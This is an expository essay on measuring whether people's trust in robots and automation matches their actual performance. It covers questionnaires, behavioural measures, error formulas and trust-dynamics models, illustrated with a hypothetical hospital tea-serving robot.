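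Treating every failure as equally harmful can hide the failures that matter most. In 1,000 corridor trips, the robot fails 50 times, and each successful trip counts as a gain of 1. If every failure is a spill, counted as a loss of 9, the ward comes out 500 ahead. If 49 are spills and one is a burn, counted as a loss of 999, the ward ends up 490 behind with the same success rate. Pagliarani and colleagues say for a similar reason that one unexplained lunge or spike in force may outweigh many uneventful trials.

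Rare failures are also hard to detect. Ruth had seen the ward robot deliver thirty cups in a row. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would do this only about 4 per cent of the time, so the thirty cups are reasonable evidence that the ward robot does better than that with similar patients. But a robot that succeeds 97 per cent of the time would do it about 40 per cent of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is above 99 per cent, Ruth would need to see about 300 successes without a failure. Few nurses will watch a robot for that long, so for dangerous jobs they have to rely on other people's tests.

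### Judging reliance before and after the event

The rule that a person should choose the option with the higher expected payoff comes from statistical decision theory. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to people who can follow either an AI system's advice or their own judgement. Many researchers instead define appropriate reliance as accepting a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about AI tools for lawyers, uses that definition and measures how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The definition suits lawyers, who can look up a case before citing it, but it suits the tea robot less well because the nurse must decide before anybody knows whether this trip will end in a spill. Under that definition, she relies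 on the robot wrongly on about one trip in twenty, even if she could not have chosen better.

Guo and colleagues show that the definition can also lead to contradictions. In some experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of the loss comes from accepting bad advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much. Judging a decision by what the person could know at the time removes the contradiction, but it goes against a strong habit of judging decisions by their results. Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success when it ended in a head injury, however sound the reasoning.

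A person can also rely on a machine the right amount but on the wrong occasions, and Guo and colleagues measure the loss from this separately from the loss from relying on it too much or too little. In the ward robot example, each success gains 1 and each failure loses 9. A handover to a sitting patient gains 0.8 on average, and a handover to a patient lying down loses 1.5. In 1,000 handovers, 800 of them to sitting patients, a nurse who uses the robot only for those 800 gains 640. Ruth uses it for everyone and gains 340. Another nurse might use it for 80 per cent of handovers, which is the right share, but ignore how the patient is positioned. She would gain about 272, less than Ruth. Ruth's loss comes entirely from relying on the robot too much, while the other nurse's comes entirely from failing to tell good occasions from bad ones.

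Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, hold that people can reasonably rely on a system or reject its output only if they assess its trustworthiness accurately. But some errors in that assessment don't change the decision. Suppose nurses should use a robot if it succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, and its real success rate is 92 per cent. A nurse who estimates 99 per cent is seven points out but still right to use the robot, though partly by luck, while one who estimates 89 per cent is only three points out and wrongly decides not to use it.

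### Trust that matches by luck

Trust can also be accurate by luck. Daniel, a new nurse, rates his trust in the ward robot at 97 because he likes its round face and well-designed touchscreen. Its capability with sitting patients is 98, so his trust is almost perfectly calibrated. But he would trust a much worse robot just as much if it had the same face and screen.

Jacovi and colleagues would call Daniel's trust unwarranted. They consider trust warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, so changing what the machine can do would change the trust. In their example, a user trusts an AI model because of its attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a well-funded project can pay for both, but the interface does not make the model good. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted even if the model never fails. They also cite a study by Ghassemi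 and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

The cause of trust matters because a robot's performance can change. If the gripper wears out and the success rate falls to 80 per cent, Daniel's trust will stay at 97 until he notices something other than the robot's face. Based on this principle, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the machine better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust would indicate how much of it was warranted. It makes sense to treat warrant as a matter of degree, because even Daniel would presumably lose trust in a robot that dropped every cup. If any possible change in trust were enough, almost everyone's trust would count as warranted.

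Duenser and Douglas treat "calibrated" and "warranted" as synonyms, and Jacovi and colleagues mention that others do too. On the causal definition, the terms have different meanings. Daniel's trust is calibrated but unwarranted. Amina's is warranted because it responds to what the robot can do: she trusts it less when a patient lies down. But it is uncalibrated, because she underrates the robot by 30 points with every patient. She is probably easier to help than Daniel, because she already pays attention to the right thing and only needs to raise her estimates.

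Philosophers draw a similar distinction based on evidence instead of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified if it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* equates calibrated trust with well-grounded trust and points out that either kind can exist without the other. Daniel's trust, for example, is well-grounded but not justified. If the ward manager showed Carl an honest record of 98 per cent and a sensor then failed overnight, his trust would be justified but not well-grounded.

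For Carl's trust to continue to pass the causal test, the hospital has to keep the record up to date, so that a change in the robot's performance eventually changes his trust. If the hospital prints the record once and pins it to the wall, his trust will soon depend on the robot's performance as little as Daniel's does.

### Is trustworthiness a property of the robot alone?

Writers who agree that trust should match trustworthiness disagree about what trustworthiness includes. Carli and Najjar treat it as a property of the object itself, connected with competence and efficiency, that engineers can build in and measure. On their view, a robot is suitable or unsuitable for its task whatever anyone thinks of it. This easily explains why one person trusts a reliable robot and another doesn't trust the same robot, since the two bring different experiences to it.

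Duenser and Douglas also call trustworthiness a property of the system, but they consider the people who design, develop, deploy and use a system equally important to whether it is trustworthy. On their view, the tea robot might become less trustworthy as soon as the hospital cancelled its servicing, even before it started spilling more tea.

Pagliarani and colleagues define trustworthiness more broadly, as the extent to which a robot supports appropriate reliance in a given context. Their definition also counts whether people can anticipate the robot and understand its limits. They would report trustworthiness as a profile for particular users, tasks and conditions, and they reject a single universal score. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) likewise bases trustworthiness on mutual understanding, in which the robot interprets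 people's actions accurately and makes its own intentions clear.

Two tea robots might each fail on one corridor trip in twenty if nobody steps in. One stops and flashes a light when its load becomes unsteady, while the other gives no warning. If the light lets nurses prevent nine failures out of ten, that robot's trips will succeed 99.5 per cent of the time, which is enough even for scalding tea. Visitors who do not know what the light means will not prevent any failures, so the robot is more trustworthy among nurses than among such visitors. Pagliarani and colleagues' definition captures this difference. On a narrow reading of Carli and Najjar, however, the two robots are equally trustworthy because only their own competence at carrying tea counts.

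Their definition of trustworthiness as support for appropriate reliance is also circular if appropriate reliance means relying on a robot as far as it is trustworthy. A nurse couldn't use either idea to decide how far to rely on the robot. The threshold avoids this circularity because it defines wise reliance by the robot's success rate and the consequences of failure, without mentioning trustworthiness. One can then assess how well the robot helps people rely on it wisely. This requires measuring capability separately, and Pagliarani and colleagues propose comparing users' estimates of a robot's limits with values established by testing.

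The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the definitions. Carli and Najjar judge a robot's suitability for a task, and Jacovi and colleagues call a machine trustworthy if it can keep a particular contract in a particular context, so both make trustworthiness depend on more than the robot itself. They still disagree about whether people's understanding of the robot is part of its trustworthiness. The narrower meaning, which leaves that understanding out, works better for calibration, because a nurse can match her trust to a success rate but can hardly match it to a profile that already includes how well she understands the robot. A hospital deciding which tea robot to buy needs the broader meaning, because success rate alone would give it no reason to pay extra for the light.

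## How are robots evaluated by the match between trust and performance?

To find out whether trust matches performance, an evaluator has to measure both what a robot does and what people expect of it, for the same function and in the same conditions. Suppose a hospital counts how often its ward robot delivers cups to patients who are sitting up, then asks the nurses how much they trust "the robot". If one nurse, Carl, reports low trust, the hospital can't tell whether he has misjudged those deliveries or rightly distrusts the robot's choking alarm, which mostly goes off for no reason.

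### What the robot does

To measure the robot's performance, the evaluator needs its success rate for each function in each condition that affects that rate. Experimenters often set this rate themselves. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust, and most of these deliberately varied the system's capability. For instance, Chen and colleagues gave participants systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable.

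Tests of real robots often include only a few attempts. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, collected researchers' results for 16 household tasks, such as moving a pot from the sink to the stove. In one of their examples, a robot has succeeded in four out of five attempts, or 80 per cent. Its long-run success rate could plausibly be anything from 28 to 99 per cent. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, the range would shrink to about 71 to 87 per cent. The five-attempt test therefore doesn't show that a nurse who expects 60 per cent is wrong.

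Evaluators and users must also agree on what counts as success. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one video it threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42 per cent of participants judged this a success. If a robot bins the right object in 80 attempts out of 100 and the wrong one in 10, a user who counts both as successes will put its success rate at 90 per cent. A researcher would record that the user overestimated the robot by ten percentage points, although the user counted correctly and only misunderstood the task.

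### What people report

Researchers can measure a person's trust through questionnaires, observed behaviour, or bodily signals such as heart rate and eye movements. Bodily signals are hard to interpret. For example, a nurse's pulse may rise because she doubts the robot or because she has just climbed the stairs. According to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), questionnaires remain the most common method in robot research because they are cheap and easy to repeat.

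In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the most widely used trust questionnaires, designed for automated systems in general. It appears in 16 of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of robots that act on their own initiative, adapts four of the questionnaire's statements, including "I can trust the robot system" and "The robot system is reliable." People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is their trust score. The score describes their trust in robots generally, so there is no particular success rate to compare it with.

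Other questionnaires are specific to robots and differ in what they treat as trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two of them. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale asks people to judge performance, with questions such as "What percent of the time was the robot reliable". A questionnaire for industrial robots by Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb also asks about feelings, such as whether the robot's movements made people uneasy. It has ten statements with five possible answers, according to the University of Bologna's page on the *Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration questionnaire*. Carl might give the ward robot a high percentage on Schaefer's scale and still report unease on the industrial questionnaire.

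*Intent-Handover* (2025), which tested a robot that hands objects to people, used the competence, reliability and benevolence parts of a questionnaire called the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. An evaluator can compare the competence and reliability scores with the robot's record of handovers. No such record exists for benevolence, so averaging all three scores would make the result harder to check.

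In *Can you trust your trust measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021), some participants could answer that a trust question did not apply to a particular robot or to robots in general. They used these options, especially for questions about social aspects of trust. Yet their average scores did not differ significantly from those of participants without the options. An average trust score may therefore include answers to questions that make little sense to the people answering them.

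Researchers usually check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer related statements consistently. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* reports a high alpha of 0.95 for its industrial questionnaire, but Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, advise keeping alpha below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a higher value suggests that the statements repeat each other. A high alpha also doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since alpha could be high even if every nurse overrated the robot on every statement.

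Even a carefully built questionnaire may not measure what it is meant to measure. The HRI Scale Database (2024) rates robot questionnaires against a list of guidelines. It gives Yagoda and Gillan's questionnaire 77 per cent, but says the final questions do not capture trust as Yagoda and Gillan defined it.

A single question sometimes detects changes in trust as well as a long questionnaire. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared one question with two validated questionnaires in a scenario about screening patients for Covid-19, and found all three equally sensitive. A single question is useful on a busy ward, but the scenario contained distinct breaks in trust, which are easier to detect than a gradual decline. Detecting a change in trust also doesn't show whether trust matches the robot's performance, because a nurse whose rating drops from 6 to 3 after a failure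 may still trust the robot too much.

### Why a rating cannot be subtracted from a success rate

Subtracting a trust rating on a 7-point scale from a robot's success rate gives a meaningless result, because nobody has established that a 1 stands for a robot that always fails or a 7 for one that never fails. Suppose Amina rates her trust in a robot at 5 out of 7, and the robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time. One researcher might divide 5 by 7 to get 71 per cent and conclude that her trust is 9 percentage points too low. Another might note that the scale starts at 1, which puts a 5 two-thirds of the way from the bottom to the top, and conclude that her trust is 13 percentage points too low.

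The steps between ratings may also be unequal. Amina might move from 4 to 5 after one good week but need a year to move from 6 to 7. Her ratings rank her levels of trust but don't show how far apart they are. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robot failures, therefore analyses trust ratings with cumulative link models, which use the order of the ratings without assuming equal steps.

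Sheidlower and colleagues' study shows how easily ratings can mislead. Participants used a five-point scale to rate their confidence that a robot would complete a household task. When they chose the highest rating, the robot's estimated success rate averaged only about 76 per cent. This may be miscalibration, as Sheidlower and colleagues suggest, but people can strongly agree that they are confident in a robot without expecting it to succeed every time. They may think that three successes in four is good enough for a task such as moving a carrot.

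The same study also turned ratings into predictions, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. Participants who saw the robot's estimated success rate were right 61.9 per cent of the time. Someone who agreed every time would have been right about 66 per cent of the time, because that was the robots' average success rate and the videos showed successes and failures in line with each robot's rate. Counting neutral answers as predictions of failure may have made participants look worse at judging the robots than they were.

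A better method is to ask people for the number directly: "Out of the next 100 cups for patients lying down, how many will the robot deliver without a spill?" If someone answers 90 and the measured rate is 75, both numbers have the same unit, so the difference means that the person overestimates the robot by 15 cups per 100.

In Violette and colleagues' experiment, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. Anyone who wanted to keep the money should have chosen the robot only if they thought it would succeed at least half the time. The researchers combined each bet with a confidence rating from 1 to 5 to give a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). Unlike the bet, this score has no clear meaning as a percentage. An experimenter could get a percentage by replacing the coin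 with lotteries that win 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. A participant who prefers the robot to the 70 per cent lottery, but not to the 80 per cent one, expects it to succeed between 70 and 80 per cent of the time.

Estimates and bets measure beliefs about the robot, but not feelings such as Carl's unease. A researcher who wants to measure both should collect a rating as well as an estimate, but compare only the estimate with the robot's record.

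### What people do

Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust: Recent Concepts and Evaluations in Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed 33 experiments from 2018 and 2019. They describe objective measures of trust as far rarer than questionnaires, although 19 of the 33 experiments included one. These measures fall into four groups:

- **Intervening.** Pedersen and colleagues counted how often people took control of a simulated self-driving car. Participants received a small electric shock if it crashed.
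- **Delegating.** Rossi and colleagues presented an emergency and asked people whether they would deal with it themselves, leave it to the robot or work with it.
- **Changing one's own behaviour.** Jayaraman and colleagues measured how much space pedestrians left between themselves and an automated car in virtual reality.
- **Following advice.** Christensen and colleagues had a robot guide people through a maze without sight, and timed how long they followed it once it was obviously leading them in a circle.

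Trust can be measured more finely when a person and a robot work side by side. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses the delay between the robot's movement and the person's response, and how closely the person's hand speed matches the robot's speed. A long delay may indicate doubt, but on a ward it may only mean that the nurse was talking to a patient.

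Some behavioural measures of trust cannot be compared with performance. Behrens and colleagues asked people to tell a robot an embarrassing story and their login details for a website. Law and Scheutz class this as a measure of relation-based trust, the trust people place in a robot as a social partner. The robot had no task to perform, so there was no success rate to compare with people's trust.

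Even a good count of interventions measures only how much people rely on a robot, not whether they rely on it at the right moments. Suppose the ward robot attempts 100 handovers and would fail in 20 of them if nobody stepped in. Two nurses each step in 20 times, so both have an override rate of 20 per cent. One steps in exactly when the robot is about to fail and prevents every failure. The other steps in at random, so on average she prevents 4 failures and interrupts 16 handovers that would have gone well.

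To tell these nurses apart, an evaluator has to know what the robot would have done without them. That is hard on a real ward because, once a nurse takes the cup, nobody finds out whether the robot would have spilled it. Experimenters can avoid the problem by planning the failures in advance.

Researchers can also work out the best possible behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by eye or by passing images to an automated aid, with credit for speed and accuracy. They used the aid's reliability to calculate how many images people should pass to it. In one condition, passing on 18 images counted as overtrust and passing on only 10 counted as undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that this is strictly a measure of reliance, since people may have passed on more images just to save work.

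### Calculating the mismatch

Once estimates and success rates have the same unit, several formulas can summarise the difference. For each function *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the robot's actual success rate and *e<sub>i</sub>* the person's estimate. The signed error is

*d<sub>i</sub>* = *e<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>i</sub>*

so a positive error means that the person overestimates the robot. For *n* functions, the usual summaries are:

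- mean signed error = (1/*n*) Σ *d<sub>i</sub>*
- mean absolute error = (1/*n*) Σ |*d<sub>i</sub>*|
- slope = Σ (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā*)(*e<sub>i</sub>* − *ē*) / Σ (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā*)²

Here *ā* and *ē* are the average success rate and the average estimate. The slope is how many points the estimates rise, on average, when actual success rises by one point. It measures what Lee and See call resolution.

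Consider a hospital robot that hands over cups, opens doors and carries linen, and two people who use it.

| | Actual success | User A's estimate | User B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over cups | 60% | 78% (+18) | 50% (−10) |
| Opening doors | 80% | 79% (−1) | 70% (−10) |
| Carrying linen | 95% | 78% (−17) | 85% (−10) |
| Mean signed error | | 0 | −10 |
| Mean absolute error | | 12 | 10 |
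| Slope | | 0.003 | 1 |

A's mean signed error is zero only because a large overestimate for cups cancels the underestimates for doors and linen. A's slope of almost zero shows that A can hardly tell the functions apart. B's slope is perfect even though every estimate is ten points too low. The two users have similar mean absolute errors, which don't show that A overestimates one function while B underestimates all of them.

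These differences affect how each person uses the robot. Suppose it is worth using for any function in which it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. It should then open doors and carry linen, but nurses should handle the cups. A uses it for all three functions, and B uses it only for linen. Each makes one wrong decision, but A's may lead to water being spilled on a patient, while B's means that somebody has to walk to the door. B's estimates are also easier to correct, because adding ten points to each would make them all right.

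The averages also treat every function as equally common. If 900 of the robot's 1,000 jobs are handing over cups and the other two functions account for 50 each, A's mean signed error rises from zero to about +15 points. To find out how wrong A will be in practice, an evaluator should weight the errors by how often the robot performs each function.

Wischnewski and colleagues' review found that researchers most often use a weaker test, comparing trust between people who use a more reliable system and people who use a less reliable one. If the more reliable system gets more trust, researchers treat this as evidence of calibration. But this test can miss large overestimates. If one group estimates an 85 per cent success rate for a robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and another estimates 95 per cent for one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the more reliable robot gets more trust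 even though the group using the less reliable robot overestimates it by 25 points.

Other studies treat a higher correlation between trust and capability as better calibration, but this can also mislead. If somebody estimated 68, 70 and 71.5 per cent for the robot's three functions, the correlation with actual success would be 1, but the slope would be only 0.1. The estimates would rise by a tenth of a percentage point for each percentage point of actual success, which is far too little.

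Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, measured "trust sensitivity", which is how much a person's trust changes as a system's reliability changes. Wischnewski and colleagues report that Merritt's team recognised that a person can be too sensitive. A user whose estimates of a robot's success rate fall by 40 points when the actual rate falls by 20 has a slope of 2, and may give up on a robot that is still useful.

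### Can a high trust score show overtrust?

Beltrão and colleagues tried to make the Human-Computer Trust Scale easier to interpret by dividing its scores into undertrust, adequate trust and overtrust. The questionnaire has nine statements about a system's competence, its benevolence, its risks and the laws that protect its users. People answer each from 1 to 5, and the researcher reverses the answers about risk, then averages all nine to get the trust score. In two studies, with 711 and 227 participants, people also described their trust by choosing one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

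Beltrão and colleagues merged neighbouring phrases until the groups' average scores differed significantly in both studies, which left four groups. The group with the highest trust averaged only about 3.7 out of 5 in each study. The researchers used the statistical uncertainty around the highest and lowest groups' averages to set cut-offs between levels of trust. A score of 2.30 or less counts as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or more as overtrust.

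A person can score in the top range without strongly agreeing with any statement. Suppose a nurse agrees with the seven favourable statements about the ward robot and answers "neutral" to the two about risk. Her score is 34/9, or about 3.78, so she counts as overtrusting it. If she instead agreed that the robot was risky, her score would be 32/9, or about 3.56, and her trust would count as adequate. Neither result depends on how often the robot spills water. A change in her opinion of government regulation could move her from one range to the other.

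Researchers can tell whether a high trust score shows overtrust only if they know what score the system's performance warrants. Beltrão and colleagues did not measure how well the facial recognition and payment systems in their studies worked. They classed the top of the scale as overtrust only because they assumed from the start that complete trust may be too much. They acknowledge that this assumption may have influenced their score ranges, which they offer as a guide to a first interpretation, not as a rule.

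The scale can still be useful before anybody has used a robot, the stage it was designed for. If the nurses on one ward score 4.5 and those on another score 2, the hospital has reason to expect different problems when the robot arrives. It could then ask both groups to estimate the robot's success rate and compare their estimates with its test results.

### Reporting overestimation and underestimation separately

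Pagliarani and colleagues proposed a more direct comparison in 2026. An evaluator asks users to estimate limits that matter to the interaction, such as the robot's success rate, how far it can sense and how much contact it can safely make. The evaluator then subtracts the values found in testing from these estimates and reports overestimation and underestimation separately. The report should also state who the users were, how much experience they had with the robot and how the evaluator obtained their estimates.

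Pagliarani and colleagues give no formula for averaging the two kinds of error, but a simple one follows from the signed errors. *O* is the sum of the sizes of the overestimates divided by the number of functions, and *U* is the same for the underestimates. For user A, *O* and *U* are both 6 points. For user B, *O* is 0 and *U* is 10. The mean signed error is *O* − *U*, and the mean absolute error is *O* + *U*. *O* and *U* do not show which function user A overestimates, so the evaluator should still report each function's result.

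It makes sense to keep the two errors apart because they have different consequences and remedies. A nurse who overestimates the robot needs to learn when it fails, while one who underestimates it may need to see it succeed. Evaluators also need to interpret the sign of an error carefully, because for contact force the negative error is the dangerous one. If a patient expects the arm to press with 10 newtons and it presses with 25, the signed error is −15, but the patient has overestimated how gentle the robot is.

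Pagliarani and colleagues also suggest recording people's behaviour in the same sessions by counting how often they intervene or override the robot, avoid it unnecessarily, or pull away to protect themselves. They want both kinds of evidence because what people report about a robot often differs from how they behave with it. In the cup handover, for example, an evaluator would ask the patient how hard they expect the arm to press, measure the actual force and note whether the patient flinches. If a patient expects a gentle touch and still flinches, the robot may be moving in a way that alarms people, and better information about its force may not help.

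Collecting both measures also helps a hospital decide which errors to correct first. Suppose two nurses overestimate the robot's performance by 20 points with patients who are lying down. One still stands beside it during every handover, and the other leaves the room. The second nurse's patients are in more danger.

Pagliarani and colleagues also want evaluators to repeat these measurements over time. They present the measures as candidates that researchers still have to validate, and they report no results from using them. They do not say how much error is acceptable, which depends on the decision the estimate will guide.

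### How common are such evaluations?

Complete evaluations of this kind seem to be rare. Wischnewski and colleagues began with more than 1,000 papers and kept the 96 that compared trust with capability in some way. Only 18 of these measured how far people's behaviour departed from the ideal. None was a field study. Only two of the 96 were medical, partly because in many of the medical papers they examined, researchers tried to increase trust without checking whether it was warranted.

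The variety of questionnaires makes it hard to compare one robot with another. Firmino de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on trust in robots in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*. They found that 26.5 per cent of the articles used questions written for that study alone, 23.5 per cent combined several kinds of measure, and 20.6 per cent used validated instruments. If one hospital asks users whether its robot "appeared trustworthy" and another asks them to estimate its success rate, the results cannot show which robot's users are better calibrated.

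Some experiments with robots have partly measured the match between trust and performance. Gombolay and colleagues had a robot and a computer suggest how to assign nurses on a hospital ward, and made some suggestions good and others bad. According to Law and Scheutz, people working with the robot tended to accept the good suggestions and reject the bad ones, while people working with the computer were more likely to accept bad ones. This measures whether reliance fits performance, but not whether the nurses judged the robot accurately.

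Sheidlower and colleagues gave participants success rates from real robots, which many experiments on trust lack, and found that ratings of trust and confidence rose with the success rates. An evaluator following Pagliarani and colleagues' proposal would instead ask people to estimate the success rates.

Existing standards can help measure the robot's performance. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization that limits force and pressure for different parts of the body, and a 2023 document on how to measure them. A hospital could use these to test how hard the ward robot's arm presses, but it would still have to ask patients how hard they expect the arm to press.

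Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, planned an experiment to measure trust, reliance and capability together, each on a scale with a true zero. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. About 100 people would play an online game, sorting shapes on a conveyor belt with an automated partner called Otto. Otto would sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its shapes in time, depending on the round. Players would choose how much of the work to give Otto and regularly report how much they trusted it.

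Even with such scales, the numbers for reliance and capability should not necessarily be equal. The game's speed lets a player working alone sort about 80 of every 100 shapes. If the player can always sort up to 80, the best plan is to give Otto only the other 20, whatever its capability. With Otto at 80 per cent capability, together they will sort 96 shapes. A player who gave Otto 80 shapes because it was 80 per cent capable would sort the remaining 20 and Otto would sort 64, for a total of 84.

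## Does trust rise and fall with a robot's performance?

A nurse's trust in a robot may match its performance on Monday but be far too high by Friday, because the gripper has worn and she hasn't noticed. Whether trust stays calibrated depends on how it responds to success and failure. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises the basic finding that trust increases after an automated system succeeds and decreases after it fails. A single rating doesn't show these changes, since two people can give the same rating today after their trust has changed in different ways. Much of what researchers know about the speed and size of these changes comes from a simulated juice factory.

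### The pasteurisation plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants could leave the plant's controllers on automatic or run it by hand. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Lee and Moray measured performance as the plant's output divided by its input. In some trials the plant had a fault, so a participant who set a pump to deliver 100 litres might get only 80.

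After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered over several trials. According to Lewis and colleagues, when a fault continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then gradually recovered, even though the fault was still there. Lee and See explain that trust declines in such cases until operators understand the fault and learn to adjust for it. For example, if a pump always delivers a fifth less than requested, an operator who wants 80 litres can ask for 100.

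The operators' rising trust in a pump that was still broken would have been overtrust if they had expected it to deliver what they asked for. But a pump with a known error may help them almost as much as one that works properly, and they had learned to get more out of this one even though it had not improved.

Trust also did not fully recover after reliability improved. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller worked. Carl's robot stays in the corridor for the same reason.

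### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give it with the fitted values. With the products multiplied out, it is

T<sub>t</sub> = 0.570T<sub>t−1</sub> − 0.740F<sub>t</sub> + 0.296F<sub>t−1</sub> + 0.062P<sub>t</sub> − 0.013P<sub>t−1</sub>

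T<sub>t</sub> is trust on trial t, on a scale from 1 to 10, and T<sub>t−1</sub> is trust on the trial before. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (an error of 15 per cent) to 4 (an error of 35 per cent), and P is performance, from 0 to 100. The full model also has a random term for everything else that affects trust. The previous trial's fault has a plus sign because T<sub>t−1</sub> already includes the damage from that fault, and this term cancels part of it.

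If a fault of the largest size begins and the operator keeps performance constant, trust falls by 3.0 points on the first trial. The total loss reaches 3.5 points on the second trial and 3.8 on the third, and levels off at about 4.1. If the fault instead disappears after one trial, trust is only 0.5 points below its original level on the second trial and 0.3 on the third. Most of the effect is therefore immediate, and the rest builds up or fades over several trials. If the fault also causes a lasting 20-point drop in performance, the additional loss of trust is 1.2 points at first and 2.3 in the end.

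According to the equation, if performance stays constant, trust can't recover while a fault of the same size continues. The recovery that Lee and Moray observed would have to come from the performance terms, as operators learned to compensate for the fault.

Including trials further back did not improve the fit. An old fault still affects trust slightly, though, because trust on the previous trial partly reflects everything before it.

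The equation describes one experiment and is not a general law. If performance is perfect and there are no faults, it predicts that trust will settle at 11.4, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why the effects of past trust, faults and performance should add up. Raeth and Reising had to extend it to predict how much fighter pilots would trust their decision aids. They added a term for danger, a longer memory, and values for faults larger than any that Lee and Moray had tested.

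### How a delay in trust leads to errors

A simpler equation shows how slow changes in trust produce overtrust and undertrust:

T(next) = T + k(P − T)

Here trust and performance both run from 0 to 1, and k is the fraction of the gap between them that closes at each step. The values in this example are invented, not Lee and Moray's. Suppose k is 0.3 and a nurse's trust is 0.90 when the robot's performance falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Her trust falls to 0.81, then 0.75, then 0.70, which is still 0.10 above the robot's performance.

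If engineers now repair the robot and its performance returns to 0.90, her trust is 20 points too low. She overtrusted the robot after it broke because her trust adjusts slowly, and she now undertrusts it for the same reason as her trust climbs to 0.76, 0.80 and 0.83.

Some delay in adjusting trust is sensible, because the nurse sees only one success or failure at a time, not the robot's success rate. If she treats a spilled cup as a performance of 0, a k of 0.3 takes her trust from 0.90 to 0.63 after a single spill, even if the robot still succeeds nine times in ten. With a k of 0.05, the same spill lowers her trust only to about 0.86, but after a real decline she would need about 14 trips to close half the gap between her trust and the robot's new success rate. Slow changes in trust during an experiment are therefore not enough to show bad judgement, because even a careful observer would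 need several trials to tell a decline from bad luck.

### Why a small fault can do more damage than a large one

Muir and Moray (1996) used a similar simulation in two experiments. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and they used the automation they trusted. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant fault, so trust did not depend only on the size of the errors.

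This makes sense for anyone who has to work with the machine. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 20 per cent too little, but she has to keep checking one that delivers up to 5 per cent too much or too little at random. The second pump may therefore be more trouble, even though it is more accurate. The size of a fault did matter in Lee and Moray's plant, where small faults had little effect on trust while large ones reduced it and slowed its recovery.

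People are also more likely to keep relying on faulty automation if they already know about the fault, according to work by Victor Riley that Lee and See cite. By contrast, soldiers never used SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007, in the field. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) report in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the robot was fully operational, but soldiers didn't trust it because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Their caution was reasonable because the robot was armed.

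In Muir and Moray's experiments, any sign of incompetence significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. If trust should match results, these operators became too distrustful. But faults that don't affect the success rate may still help predict later failures. If a nurse sees the robot tilt a cup without spilling it, whether she is wrong to trust it less depends on whether tilted cups tend to come before spilled ones.

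Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend, and it is sensible as long as operators know which functions can fail from the same cause. Knowing this may be harder with a robot than with a pump. A nurse who sees the ward robot's arm miss a patient's hand might reasonably keep trusting its choking alarm, but if both depend on the same camera, she should doubt the alarm too.

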